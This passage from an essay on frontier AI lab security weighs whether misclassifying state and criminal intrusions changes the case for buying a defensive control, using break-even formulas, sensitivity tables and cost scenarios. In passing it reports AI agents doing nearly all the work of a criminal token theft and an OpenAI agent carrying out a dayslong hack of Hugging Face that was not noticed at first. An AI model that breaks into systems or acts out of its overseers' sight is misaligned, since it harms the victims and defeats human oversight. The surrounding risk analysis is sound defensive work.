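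The formula also leaves out losses that involve no break-in, so no correction to a count of intrusions would reveal them. One example is **distillation**, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's claim that seven labs based in China did this to its Claude models. The largest operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

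### Where does a decision change?

Wide uncertainty about a risk does not always make a decision hard. Suppose a developer can buy a control that costs $45 million a year and stops 60% of state intrusions, each of which would cost it $1 billion. The control saves $600 million multiplied by the annual rate of state intrusions, so it pays for itself if the rate is above

45 / (0.60 × 1,000) = 0.075

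This break-even point corresponds to 37.5 state intrusions among the 200, and the labelled rate of 0.08 is just above it. If false alarms outnumber misses by three or more, the true number is 37 or fewer and the control costs more than it saves.

Setting the corrected rate equal to 0.075 and solving for specificity shows which error rates change the decision. The control pays if

Sp > (0.49 + 0.15 × Se) / 0.65

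| Sensitivity | Specificity needed for the control to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | Above 0.892 |
| 0.70 | Above 0.915 |
| 0.80 | Above 0.938 |
| 0.90 | Above 0.962 |

Higher sensitivity weakens the case for the control because analysts have missed fewer state intrusions. Four of the sixteen combinations of sensitivity and specificity in the grid give a rate below break-even: the three with a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.70 or more, and the one with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90. In the Monte Carlo simulation, the control pays for itself in about two thirds of the rounds, or about 60% when chance variation in the labels is included.

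On average, the control saves about $3 million a year more than it costs. It has a net cost of $15 million a year if the true rate is 0.05 and a net saving of $32 million if the true rate is 0.129. A developer that knew the true share could avoid buying the control when it would cost more than it saves. Averaged over the simulation, that knowledge would be worth about $2 million a year, which is roughly the most this developer should spend on checking labels for this decision alone.

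Epidemiologists use the same method of working backwards from a result. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* calculates how common undocumented stress in the comparison group would have to be to have hidden a true hazard 20%, 30% or 50% higher in the stressed group.

Lash and colleagues call this **target adjustment** and identify two problems that also apply here. Knowing which error rates would change a decision may affect how plausible they seem, so a developer should settle its ranges before it calculates the break-even point. The method is also hard to interpret when there are several sources of error. If firms detect fewer than two thirds of state intrusions, the control is worth its cost for every combination in the grid, assuming that undetected intrusions cost as much as detected ones and that the control stops them equally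 often. An analysis of labelling errors alone would make this decision look closer than it is.

### Does the attacker's capability matter more than the sponsor?

A security engineer might object that defences respond to what intruders can do, regardless of who pays them. RAND's tiers, which rank attackers by their resources, support this view, as do recent events. Hacktron's three researchers had no government behind them, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had no sponsor. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes people who say OpenAI did not at first notice its agent's dayslong hack.

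AI has also given criminals some of the abilities that used to distinguish states. CyberScoop reports that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, obtained more than 2,100 access tokens for over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in how well they coordinated their attacks rather than in technical skill.

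As criminals' capabilities approach those of states, labelling an intrusion as state or criminal becomes less useful for estimating the total risk. Suppose the controls in the earlier example still stop 30% of state intrusions but now stop only 60% of criminal ones. Changing the state share from 0.167 to 0.375 then raises the residual annual risk from 16.5% to 18.5%. When the controls stopped 90% of criminal intrusions, the same change raised it from 7.7% to 12.2%. The developer faces more risk when criminals are more capable, but labelling errors add less uncertainty to the estimate.

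Sorting intrusions by capability would still require a correction, because analysts would sometimes assign the wrong tier. The same four-cell table and formula would apply, with "OC4 or above" in place of "state". The error rates might even be higher, because an intruder who gets in easily has no need to reveal all their abilities.

The sponsor also affects what happens after a break-in, so the same break-in can lead to very different losses. In the campaigns that CyberScoop describes, an actor aligned with Russian intelligence stole a development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent days working out its architecture and the details of an unannounced product. A criminal with the same access might have demanded a ransom and moved on.

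States may also be more likely to attack again. RAND points out that once a state has the tools and infrastructure, one more operation costs much less than building the capability did. An attacker's capability is a better guide than its sponsor for a developer deciding which defences to build, but knowing the sponsor still adds information when forecasting how often attackers will try and how much damage a successful attack would do.

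### Are the losses too large for the correction to matter?

The loss from a stolen frontier model might be so large that no plausible correction would change whether a developer should buy a control with a fixed price. With a loss of $10 billion per state intrusion, the $45 million control is worth buying at any rate above 0.0075, and the lowest rate in the grid is nearly seven times that. Within the suggested ranges, labelling errors can change the decision only if the loss is between about $580 million and $1.5 billion.

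But an average intrusion costs less than a stolen model, since most intrusions may never reach the weights. If the weights are worth $10 billion and the probability *q* that an intrusion leads to their theft is 0.064, the expected loss from theft is $640 million per intrusion, which is back within the range where the labels matter. If *q* were 0.512, the expected loss would be about $5.1 billion, and the control would be worth its cost for every combination in the grid.

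Larger losses also justify more expensive controls. At $10 billion per intrusion, a control that stops 60% of state intrusions is worth up to $300 million a year if the rate is 0.05 and up to $770 million if it is 0.129. Both figures are proportional to the loss, so labelling errors change the justified budget by a factor of 2.6 whatever the loss. A developer that has already bought every cheap measure has to decide whether to buy expensive ones, such as those required for RAND's fourth security level, and some of those decisions will be close.

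The size of the loss may not affect a developer's choice between controls. Suppose a developer has the money or staff for only one of two measures, one that stops 60% of state intrusions and another that stops 15% of criminal ones. If every intrusion costs the same, whatever the amount, the first measure prevents more losses whenever states carry out more than 20% of intrusions. The corrected state shares in the grid run from 12.5% to 32%, so the better choice depends on the error rates.

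The objection also does not specify whose losses count. A stolen model could do most of its damage to people outside the company, so the correction may matter to a developer that counts only its own losses even if it would not matter to a government considering the same control. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks they should be required to do more.
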